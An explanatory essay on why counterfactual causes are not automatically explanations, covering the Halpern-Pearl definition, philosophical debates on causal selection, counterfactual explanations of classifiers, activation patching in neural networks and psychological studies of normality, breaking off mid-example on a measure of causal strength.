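# Why counterfactual causes are not automatically explanations, and how to filter them by relevance

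## What is a counterfactual cause, and what is an explanation?

A counterfactual cause of an event is a fact without which the event would not have happened. An explanation of the event is an answer to someone who asked why it happened. Explanations of particular events usually cite counterfactual causes, but most such causes would be useless as explanations.

Suppose someone throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. The throw is a counterfactual cause. So is gravity, if the bottle would have survived without it, yet nobody who asked why the bottle broke would accept "gravity" as the answer. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, used this example in the July 2025 version of their paper to point out that not every counterfactual cause can yield an explanation. They write algorithms that search for causes, and they mentioned two remedies: leave irrelevant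 variables out before the search, or discard irrelevant causes after it. (A physicist might object that a hard enough throw would break a bottle in orbit too. The example only needs an outcome that depended on something everybody takes for granted, and oxygen in a house fire would serve as well.)

### The but-for test

Lawyers identify this kind of cause with the but-for test, asking whether B would have happened but for A. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage sold him, and federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that "results from" requires but-for causation,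 at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill on its own, and reversed the judgment against Burrage.

Justice Scalia's opinion defends this reading as ordinary English, using the example of a baseball game. The visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1 to 0. Everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, because the team would not have won without it. Scalia granted that the victory also resulted from "a host of other necessary causes", such as skillful pitching and the league's decision to schedule the game, but thought this beside the point. It is beside the point in a courtroom, because the charge already identifies the candidate cause and the jury only has to decide whether it made the difference. Justice Gorsuch later described the procedure, in a passage that the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes,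 as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But a fan who asks why the team won has not picked out a candidate, and the league's decision to schedule the game would be a true but useless answer for that fan.

### General and actual causation

The but-for test, as used here, concerns particular events. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about general causation. It describes a tendency, and it can be true even if one particular smoker's cancer had another cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts it with the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. The claim about David concerns actual causation, which philosophers also call token or singular causation (*The Metaphysics of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

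People who want an explanation mostly want an actual cause. In one example, a patient asks what caused their own cancer and wants to hear something like "your smoking caused it". Reyd and colleagues, who give this example, see the same need among users of AI systems. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP score how much each input influenced a model's prediction, but the user still has to work out which facts made the difference.

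### Structural causal models

The but-for test requires working out what would have happened without the supposed cause, which is hard when several causes interact. A structural causal model makes this a calculation. The modeler describes the situation with variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of other variables. A full assignment of values to the exogenous variables is called a context. If the model has no feedback loops, the context determines all the endogenous values, which one finds by solving the equations in order, causes before effects.

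To find out what would have happened if a variable X had taken another value x′, we replace the equation for X with X = x′ and solve the equations again. This replacement is called an intervention, written X ← x′. It can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

In an example Halpern uses, an arsonist drops a lit match, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. The variable MD is 1 if the match was dropped, L is 1 if lightning struck, and FF is 1 if there was a forest fire. If the fire needed both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). Setting either L or MD to 0 then makes FF 0, so the match and the lightning are both but-for causes. If either was enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). Setting just one of them to 0 then leaves FF at 1, because the other still starts the fire. Neither passes the but-for test in this case, even though the fire certainly had a cause.

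### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to repair the but-for test. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes their proposals as still the most influential account of actual causality. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the 2015 "modified" definition to find out why a neural network made a given prediction.

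Let M be a model, u the context, φ the outcome, and X = x the candidate cause, where X may be one or more variables. ⊨ means that what follows it is true in the model and context before it, and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** The candidate cause and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other endogenous variables with actual values w\*, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w\* prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ.
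- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X would satisfy AC2 by itself.

AC3 removes from a cause anything that made no difference. Without it, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2, the hard part, is a but-for test in which the variables in W, called the witness, are held at their actual values. When W is empty, it is the plain but-for test.

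In the forest that needed only one source of fire, the lightning (L) is not a cause by itself. The match (MD) was dropped, and a witness can only hold it at its actual value, so the forest would still burn without the lightning. Changing both L and MD prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each part of it.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In the standard test case from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Almost everyone wants to call Suzy's throw the cause, even though without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

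The model has five endogenous variables, each 0 or 1: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws), SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle), BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and BS (the bottle shatters). The context sets ST and BT to 1. The other equations, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Because Suzy's rock arrives first, the equation for BH lets Billy's rock hit an intact bottle only if hers has missed. Solving the equations gives the actual situation, and each intervention gives a different one.

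| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Suzy throws but misses, BH held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The plain but-for test goes no further than the second row, where removing Suzy's throw sets SH to 0, which lets BH rise to 1, and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole. ST = 1 therefore satisfies AC2, with BH as the witness, and SH = 1 satisfies it by the same reasoning.

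Billy's throw has no such witness, because removing it saves the bottle only if SH is also set to 0, and SH was actually 1. His throw also cannot form a joint cause with Suzy's. Removing both throws saves the bottle, but ST already passes AC2 without BT, so the pair fails AC3. The only causes are {ST} and {SH}, as Reyd and colleagues report.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that freezing BH seems ad hoc at first, but they defend it by showing that the same method is useful elsewhere. Suppose gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. Someone who thinks it legitimate to consider salary but not perceived reliability may want to isolate the effect through salary. They can do this by varying gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. On Halpern and Pass's reading, A is an actual cause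 of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some other fact that actually held.

The requirement that the fact really obtained excludes some false causes. The 2001 definition let these in because it also allowed variables to take values they never had. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it lets us suppose that B had fired and C had not. The modified definition rules this out, since B did not fire. Halpern does not take such successes as proof that his definition is right. He knows of no convincing way to argue that for any definition of actual cause, and aims to show that his is useful.

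The verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. If it leaves out SH and BH and uses BS = ST ∨ BT, the two throws become interchangeable, like the match and the lightning. A modeler adds SH and BH after judging that it matters whose rock hit. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that the modeler must decide which variables to reason about and which to leave in the background, and they count it as a merit that people then argue over which model is better.

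The bottle model omits gravity because the modeler left it in the background. We can add it as a variable G with the actual value 1 and change the last equation to BS = G ∧ (SH ∨ BH). Setting G to 0 then saves the bottle with no other variable held fixed, so gravity is a but-for cause, which Suzy's throw is not. Halpern proved that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition, so {G} joins {ST} and {SH} on the list of causes. Nothing in AC1, AC2 or AC3 makes gravity a worse answer than the other two.

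### What an explanation adds

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis distinguished an event's causal history from the information someone gives about that history, two things that the word "cause" tends to conflate. His example is a car crash. Its causal history includes the icy road, the bald tire, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis thought it would be strange, though not false, to call the availability of petrol a cause of the crash. Gravity has roughly the same status in the bottle case.

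Lewis holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and that a why-question is a request for such information. If one person blames a car crash on the tire, another on drink and a third on the driver's bad upbringing, they may agree about the causal history and disagree only about which part of it is most salient to the inquiry.

An event's causal history is the same for everyone, but a good answer to one person can be a poor answer to another, partly because they know different things. Lewis lists "stale news" among the ways an act of explaining can go wrong. Halpern and Pass repeat an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone who already knows that Mr. Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing will not accept that fact as an explanation of his lung cancer. The same fact explains a great deal to someone who did not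 know it.

What the listener expected matters too, because someone who asks why something happened often wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative. Suppose someone asks why Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and good philosophy was also among the causes of the trip, but it would have been among the causes of a trip to any of the other places, so it doesn't answer the question. Gravity is usually irrelevant to why the bottle fell for the same reason. The person asking presumably expected the bottle to stay standing, and gravity would have acted on it then too.

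Which answer explains best also depends on what the listener wants it for. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues imagine someone asking what would have had to be different for them not to get heartburn. "Less stomach acid" and "a banana instead of the fried chicken" are both true, but the second seems more useful because nobody can directly control their stomach acid.

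Lewis would not have built a special theory around these faults. He wrote that they can also spoil an account of Melbourne's rail and tram network, which can be out of date for the hearer, cover the wrong lines, or contain too much to take in. If he was right, the problem with citing gravity is in how the explanation is given, and the definition of a cause doesn't need to change. Halpern and Pearl also kept that definition unchanged, and wrote a separate definition of explanation that depends on what the listener knows.

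An answer has to be true, however well it suits the listener. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, treats a true belief about some cause as necessary for understanding why something happened; philosophers dispute whether it is also sufficient. An answer that is familiar or offers a clear plan of action can make listeners feel they understand when they don't. Lewis gives the example of a man who hopes to find the CIA behind every current event. If the CIA did play a part, an explainer does well to mention it, since the man cares most about that part of the history. If it did not, the explainer should tell him so.

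## Why does the counterfactual test return causes that nobody would cite?

Gravity is one of very many true but useless answers to the question of why the bottle broke. Others are that the glass was brittle, that nobody caught the rock, and that a factory had made the bottle. All of these facts pass the but-for test. Philosophers call the choice of one or a few causes from such a list causal selection, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it rests on anything more than convenience.

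### Where the extra causes come from

Many of the extra causes are standing conditions, which hold before, during and after the event. For example, a match starts a fire only if there is oxygen. If F stands for the fire, M for the match and O for the oxygen, the equation is F = M ∧ O. Swapping M and O leaves the equation unchanged, so a rule based only on the equation and the actual values (all 1) could not rank the match above the oxygen. People do prefer the match, so they must be using other information.

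Restricting causes to events excludes the law of gravitation, but not particular facts such as the Earth's pull on this rock during its flight. Lewis (1973) made this restriction in *Causation*, where he noted that the motions of the planets depend counterfactually on the law, although we would not call that dependence causal. In his later work on explanation, he counted even the presence of copper in a sample as an event in a broad sense, and the presence of oxygen in a room seems no different.

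Other useless causes lie far back in time. A traffic accident may have depended on a driver running a red light, but as Quillien and Lucas (2023) point out, it also depended on the invention of the automobile. Many more causes lie in between. In the last second before the car crash that Lewis describes, the blind corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve, the swerve led to a skid on the icy road, and the skid made the drunk driver brake, which only made matters worse. Lewis thought the only question about the size of causal histories in general was whether they are "infinite or merely enormous".

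Lewis's 1973 analysis makes the list even longer. He wanted causation to be transitive, so he counted as a cause any event connected to the outcome by a chain in which each event depends on the one before. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats a problem case from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, so under Lewis's definition the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival. The but-for test more sensibly excludes the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it hadn't rolled.

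Absences probably add more causes than anything else. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, discuss a man called Jack who promises to water his neighbor's houseplant, forgets, and spends the evening in front of the television. The plant dies. It would have lived if Jack had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen had watered it, and she was watching television too. Let W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ record whether each person on Earth waters the plant, and let D be its death:

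D = ¬(W₁ ∨ W₂ ∨ … ∨ Wₙ)

Every W is actually 0, and setting any one of them to 1 saves the plant. The death therefore has about eight billion but-for causes, and no witness is required to establish any of them. In a similar case, Baltimore (2011) observes that common sense blames the gardener's omission and treats everyone else's omissions as background conditions.

We could refuse to count absences as causes. That would exclude the Queen, but also Jack, whom nearly everybody wants to cite. When Lewis returned to the problem in *Causation As Influence*, he saw no use in giving such cases another name, since the account would still have to include them. He accepted that absences cause a great deal. For example, the absence of nerve gas from the air is keeping us alive, though we rarely have a reason to mention it.

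A single cause can also appear on the list under several descriptions. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red patches. She pecks at a scarlet patch. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, compares three explanations: the patch was scarlet, it was red, or it was colored. "Red" seems best, because "scarlet" might make a listener think a crimson patch would have failed, and "colored" might make them think a blue one would have worked.

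The but-for test can return "colored" and "scarlet" as causes of Sophie's pecking, as well as "red". "Colored" passes because she would not have pecked without a colored patch. Whether "scarlet" passes depends on what replaces it, because she would have pecked at a crimson patch but not a blue one. Condition AC2 requires only one alternative that prevents the outcome, so blue is enough to make "scarlet" a cause. McDonnell adds that "scarlet" and "colored" stop being misleading if the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches. This restriction changes the alternatives a listener has to consider without changing anything about Sophie.

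### Is the choice arbitrary?

John Stuart Mill thought there was no principled way to shorten such a list. In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he considers a person who eats a certain dish and dies. People would say that the dish caused the death, but it also required a particular bodily constitution, a particular state of health and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. For Mill, the real cause is all these conditions together, and people choose one of them capriciously. People do sometimes cite gravity. In another of Mill's examples, they say that a stone sinks in water because the Earth attracts it, though they could just as well say that it sinks because it is denser than water.

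Lewis wrote that people may select abnormal causes, causes under human control, causes they think good or bad, "or just those we want to talk about". He set aside these "principles of invidious discrimination" because he wanted to settle first what it is to be one of the causes at all, which leaves open whether the principles follow a pattern.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people pick out voluntary human acts and conditions that are abnormal in the situation as causes. Oxygen is normal in a house, so nobody cites it as the cause of a house fire, but they may well cite it if the fire broke out in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out. What counts as abnormal can vary with the person asking. In one of their examples, a peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an international food authority blames the government's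 failure to build up reserves.

In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), Germund Hesslow argued that the cause we select depends on what the person asking is comparing. Someone who asks why this barn burned down is comparing it with cases in which a barn did not burn, and the cause is whatever sets this case apart from those. If they are comparing it with the same barn yesterday, the match is the answer, because the oxygen was there yesterday too. J. L. Mackie had earlier made a similar proposal. He took the concept of causation to be relative to a field of background conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* notes. Suppose someone asks what caused a man's skin cancer. If they want to know why he has it now but didn't before, his exposure to radiation may be the answer. If they want to know why he got it when other men with the same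 exposure did not, the radiation is part of the background and the answer must lie elsewhere. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, also looks for the solution in what the question presupposes, which he describes as a reference class.

On this view, selection need not be capricious, because once we know which cases are being compared, what differs between them is a matter of fact. Bebb and Beebee repeat a well-known story in which Venusian scientists watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on their planet and oxygen is not, so they would say that the oxygen caused the fire. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), philosophers now agree that selection in scientific explanation has something to do with scientists' interests, but they still disagree about whether this makes it capricious. Some hold that once the aims of an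 explanation are fixed, no further personal interests need affect the selection.

### Is selection part of causation, or only of talk about it?

Mill and Lewis both assumed that the oxygen is as much a cause of the fire as the match, and that people choose which to mention. Bebb and Beebee use the name egalitarianism for the view that our ordinary concept of causation works this way. Opponents of this view think that people who deny that the Queen killed the plant are right, because her omission was not a cause. Oddly, this implies that if the Queen had made the promise instead of Jack, her omission would have been the cause, even if both had spent the day exactly as they did. Causation would then depend partly on social norms, but many philosophers want it to be a relation in nature that holds regardless of anyone's norms or interests.

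An egalitarian has to explain why people reject genuine causes. The psychological process behind people's judgments may be faulty, for instance because a wish to blame someone distorts it. Or people may know that the oxygen was a cause but find it inappropriate to say so, as with Lewis's stale news. Bebb and Beebee find that experiments have not shown which explanation is correct, or whether egalitarianism itself is. Psychologists can identify the process without showing that it is faulty. And experimenters usually ask how far people agree with a sentence such as "x caused y", so they can't tell whether someone who disagrees thinks the sentence is false or true but irrelevant.

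Some philosophers try to keep both the natural relation and the selection of causes by adding contrasts to the relation itself. On their view, a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*". Suppose an assassin gives a victim 25 milligrams of a poison when 20 are enough to kill. Giving 25 milligrams rather than none caused the victim to die rather than survive, but giving 25 rather than 20 did not. Both statements are true whoever is asking. The conversation determines which comparison "the dose caused the death" is about. At a murder trial, the comparison is with giving no poison, while for an assassin who regrets using more poison than necessary, it is with giving 20 milligrams.

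The contrasts do not distinguish Jack from the Queen, as Bebb and Beebee point out, because the alternative to not watering the plant is the same for both of them. The same objection applies to Hesslow. If he says that we compare what happened with a day on which Jack waters the plant, and never with a day on which the Queen does, he has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that Jack had promised. That explanation relies on what is normal or expected, which is where Hart and Honoré began.

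Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, doubts that there is a single concept of causation. He thinks people make many kinds of causal judgment to answer different questions, and that selection is only one of them. Part of his evidence comes from cases like Suzy and Billy's. In forthcoming work with simulated collisions, Cheng and colleagues found that how often each of the two causes occurred didn't affect people's ratings. People gave the cause that got there first the highest possible rating and the other one zero. Frequency does matter when people judge lightning and dry leaves as causes of a fire, and typically neither gets the top rating or zero.

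These results support Woodward in cases where one of the candidates did nothing, but they are less informative about oxygen. He cites an experiment by Cheng and Novick (1991) in which people did not judge a factor to be a cause at all if it was always present. He also notes that some psychologists think one process produces all the ratings, with zero for the color of a camper's shirt, a low rating for the oxygen and a high one for the match.

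Builders of a system that explains itself don't need to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that the fire depended on the oxygen and that people do not usually cite it, so the list of causes needs filtering either way. The older question of whether people select causes capriciously matters more in practice, because if they do, as Mill thought, nobody could write a general relevance filter. Woodward thinks Mill was wrong, and that selection follows regular patterns that often serve a purpose, such as finding the best place to intervene.

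### Removing what made no difference

A filter for relevance differs from a test that removes influences that made no difference, though people often confuse the two. Michael Strevens developed a test of the second kind in *Depth* (2008). When a rock breaks a window, a complete physical account includes the gravitational pull of Mars on the rock. Even at its closest, Mars moves the rock by less than a hundred-millionth of a meter during a one-second flight.

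Strevens starts with a set of statements about the causes that together entail that the window breaks. If we can delete a statement and the rest still entail the breaking, what it described made no difference. This removes the statement about Mars. We then make the remaining statements as general as we can without losing the entailment. For example, we replace the exact mass of the rock with a range of masses, any of which would have broken the window. The same procedure gives the right answer for Sophie. "The patch was red" is enough to entail that she pecks, so we don't need "scarlet". "The patch was colored" is too general to entail it.

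But gravity survives this procedure in the bottle model. If we delete the statement that there was gravity, it no longer follows that the bottle shatters. We can only replace the exact strength of gravity with a range. Oxygen survives in the same way. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that even when oxygen is worth citing, we cite the fact that there was a fair amount of it and not the particular molecules that burned. She calls the omission of such detail "vertical" and the omission of background conditions "horizontal". Strevens's test covers only the vertical kind. Franklin-Hall hopes to explain both with one principle, a trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable a connection it describes, although philosophers widely believe that the two kinds are independent.

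### Many counterfactuals for one decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A single decision it makes can have several counterfactual causes, even though its designers have chosen a short list of inputs that leaves out factors like oxygen and the Queen.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses a toy classifier for choosing where to take a friend. Its inputs are the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favorite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). It returns the beach on any hot day. It returns the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it returns the cinema. The table shows which single facts make a difference in three of the nine possible cases.

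| Case | Decision | Some change to this fact alters the decision | Every change to this fact alters the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, climbing | Beach | Temperature | Temperature |
| Mild, climbing | Mountain | Temperature, activity | Temperature, activity |
| Freezing, reading | Cinema | Temperature, activity | Neither |

On the mild day, the decision depended on both the weather and the friend's taste, and nothing in the classifier makes one a better answer than the other. Condition AC2 corresponds to the third column. The stricter test in the last column gives fewer causes, but it gives no explanation for the trip to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this problem is general, because no method can always give an answer, build it only from facts of the case, and guarantee that any change to those facts would have changed the decision.

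The list of counterfactual causes grows with realistic inputs. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) imagine that a bank's system denies a loan to Mr. Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. He might have got the loan if he had earned $35,000, or if he had earned $34,000 and enrolled on an MBA. Both statements can be true, but neither shows how much each factor mattered or how the factors interact. White and d'Avila Garcez want explanations to include an equation that at least approximately relates the inputs to the decision. They admit that the equation may be too complicated for many users, and that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most.

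Baron distinguishes partial understanding of a model's output, which requires correctly identifying at least one of its causes, from full understanding, which requires identifying all of them and no false ones. Someone auditing the bank's system might want full understanding, and a long list of causes would help with that, but Mr. Jones asked a narrower question.

One way to shorten the list is to prefer the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs, but this can end in a tie. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, give a small table of eight people, modeled on data from COMPAS, a system that estimates the risk that offenders will reoffend. One of them is a white man under 25 with a medium score. Four of the others have a different score, and each supplies a counterfactual explanation of his. Two of these explanations tie for the fewest changes, with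 two each. He differs from one woman with a low score in sex and race, and from another in sex and age. Lim and colleagues therefore also rank counterfactuals by how generally they apply. In tests on 12 datasets, this gave a single best one in over 80% of cases. The ranking does not consider who is asking, so the top counterfactual may not be the one a particular listener needs.

The but-for test can also return too few causes. McDonnell describes a system that rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's short employment contract as the reason. Because of biased training data, it would have rejected the applicant for their ethnicity anyway. A longer contract would not have changed the decision, and neither would a different ethnicity on its own, so neither fact passes the test.

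### Excess and missed causes inside a neural network

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally apply the but-for test to a network's components. In a technique called activation patching, they might give a language model the words "The manager", which should be followed by "is" rather than "are". They then replace one component's activity with the activity it has when the input is "The managers", and measure how far the output shifts from "is" toward "are". If the shift is large enough, they conclude that the component helped cause the original answer.

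A single layer can contain thousands of neurons, all of which are candidate causes. Researchers usually set a threshold, keep only the components whose effect exceeds it, and call the resulting set a circuit. Mueller describes such thresholds as arbitrary. A threshold filters components by strength, but a component with a strong effect on the output may still not help a person understand that output.

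Mueller shows this difficulty in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues a numbered list with the right number. Marks and colleagues had traced this ability partly to a feature in one of the model's middle layers that promotes the next item in a sequence. They had kept only components that affected the final output, so they could not see how the model built this feature. Mueller repeated their method with the feature as the outcome to explain. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, followed by features that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and then features that detect increasing sequences. These help explain the ability, but the circuit also contained features that respond to numbered citations, perhaps only because the test data included many of them. If researchers kept every such local cause, the circuit would soon be too large to interpret.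 Mueller recommends testing on more varied data and prioritizing the components that do most to shorten a description of the behavior.

The same interventions can also miss causes. If two neurons have similar effects and either is enough, a researcher who switches them off one at a time may conclude that neither matters, as with the lightning and the match in the forest. Backup heads, which take over when another component stops working, cause a similar problem, as Billy's rock would have done for Suzy's. Mueller expects tests on single components to find the active head and miss the backup. That can be right only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss, because with a perfect backup the output would not change and the test would miss the active head too. Holding the backup at its actual, inactive value would reveal the active head, as holding BH at 0 did for Suzy's throw.

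To find causes that work at the same time, researchers would have to switch off whole sets of components, and 100 components have about 10³⁰ subsets. Mueller suggests searching step by step instead of trying every set. Mueller also suggests switching components on in cases where they were inactive, to see whether that produces the behavior.

It is not clear how often this matters. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large language model. Usually the effects of several components add up, so each has an effect that researchers can measure. But Mueller also argues that missing a few causes would be a problem. A network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the test would then miss those kinds in particular. A relevance filter cannot recover the missed causes, because it can only remove causes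 that the search has found.

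## How do expectations decide which cause people pick?

Expectations affect which cause people pick in two ways. When someone asks why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of what they expected, and a good answer cites something that differs between the two cases. People also judge candidate causes by how normal they were, usually preferring an abnormal cause but sometimes a normal one. Psychologists have proposed formulas for this second effect.

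### The contrast in the question

Someone who asks why a bottle broke rarely adds "rather than staying whole", so the explainer has to work out the contrast. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *That's (not) the output I expected!*, note that people often explain things to each other by addressing an event the listener might have expected but that did not happen.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. He called this requirement the Difference Condition. In his example, Jones had syphilis and developed paresis, a brain disease that occurs only in people with syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Jones's syphilis explains why he got paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why he got it rather than Doe, who also had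 syphilis.

This condition is stricter than Lewis's test, by which Monash's invitation explained why Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Lipton imagines that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

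If we compare the broken bottle with an intact one beside it, the condition excludes gravity but not the rock. (The computer scientist Tim Miller has since restated contrastive explanation for structural causal models.) But several differences usually remain. The broken bottle may also have stood closer to the thrower, making it an easier target. The condition also doesn't tell us which contrast a listener has in mind. That contrast need not be something the listener expected, since a teacher can ask why one pupil passed and another failed without having predicted either result.

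### Abnormal causes

In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued that people compare an event with alternatives they think of after it happens, as well as with expectations they formed beforehand. The event seems abnormal if very different alternatives come to mind easily, so it can surprise someone who had made no prediction.

Kahneman and Miller also held that people find it easier to imagine an exceptional event replaced by a routine one than the reverse. In one of their questions, two men each give a hitchhiker a ride and are robbed. One man almost never picks up hitchhikers, and the other often does. Asked who would regret it more, 88% of participants chose the man who almost never does. That question was about regret, but they applied the same idea to causes. They thought that a why-question contrasts what happened with something more normal, and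 that a factor can answer it only if people can readily imagine that factor being otherwise, as few people do with gravity when they see a bottle break.

Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed their abnormal conditions focus model in the same year, in response to Harold Kelley, who had compared ordinary people to statisticians looking for whatever varies with the effect. Suppose Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing. If hardly anyone else trips over her feet, people tend to cite something about Ralph. If Ralph doesn't trip over anyone else's feet, they tend to cite something about Joan, and if he doesn't usually trip over hers, they tend to cite something about the occasion. Kelley treated these facts as statistical data, but Hilton and Slugoski thought that each one shows which part of the situation was abnormal.

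The listener's general knowledge often already supplies a contrast case. Most people know that shoppers usually buy something at a supermarket, so they learn little from hearing that everyone else in the shop bought something too. On this model, an abnormal cause is a difference from that contrast case, which makes the model similar to Lipton's condition and Hesslow's view of selection.

### When both causes were needed, and when either was enough

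Later experiments showed that people do not always favor the abnormal cause. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) brought several of these results together and predicted a new one.

In one of the earlier experiments, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take the receptionist's. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both of them, but participants tended to say that the professor caused it. They were significantly less inclined to say so when professors in the story were also allowed to take pens.

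The normality of one cause can also affect how people rate another. In an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than 2, which is very likely. In another version, the dice must total more than 11, which is very unlikely. In both versions, Alex gets heads, rolls a 12 and wins. Participants were less willing to say that he won because of the coin when the required dice total was unlikely. This effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

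Icard and colleagues then tested how people judge the abnormal cause itself when either cause is enough. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy follows them in some versions and breaks them in others. The detector also varies between versions, going off either only if two people are present or if at least one is. Each participant read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with a causal claim, such as that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment replaced rule-breaking with improbable events. After excluding people who misunderstood the stories, the researchers had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The table gives the average ratings.

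| What made the cause abnormal | What the outcome needed | Rating when abnormal | Rating when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Breaking a rule | Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Being improbable | Both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Being improbable | Either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People rated the abnormal cause higher when the outcome needed both causes and lower when either was enough. The reversal was smaller than the original effect but statistically significant in both experiments.

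### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that people judge a cause by imagining the situation again, sometimes with the cause and sometimes without it. The more normal the cause is, the more often they imagine it present. When they imagine it absent, they check whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been sufficient. The strength of a cause C of an outcome E is then

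κ(C, E) = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

where P is the probability of imagining C that way. Necessity is a but-for test that holds the other cause at its actual value. Sufficiency is the probability that C would bring about the outcome if the other cause, A, could vary as it normally does. If the outcome needs both, C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), which gives

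κ(C, E) = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

If either A or C alone is enough to produce the outcome, C's necessity is 0 because A would have produced it anyway. C's sufficiency is 1, so κ(C, E) = P(C).

Suppose a rare switch comes on with probability 0.2 and a common switch with probability 0.8. Today both are on and a lamp is lit.

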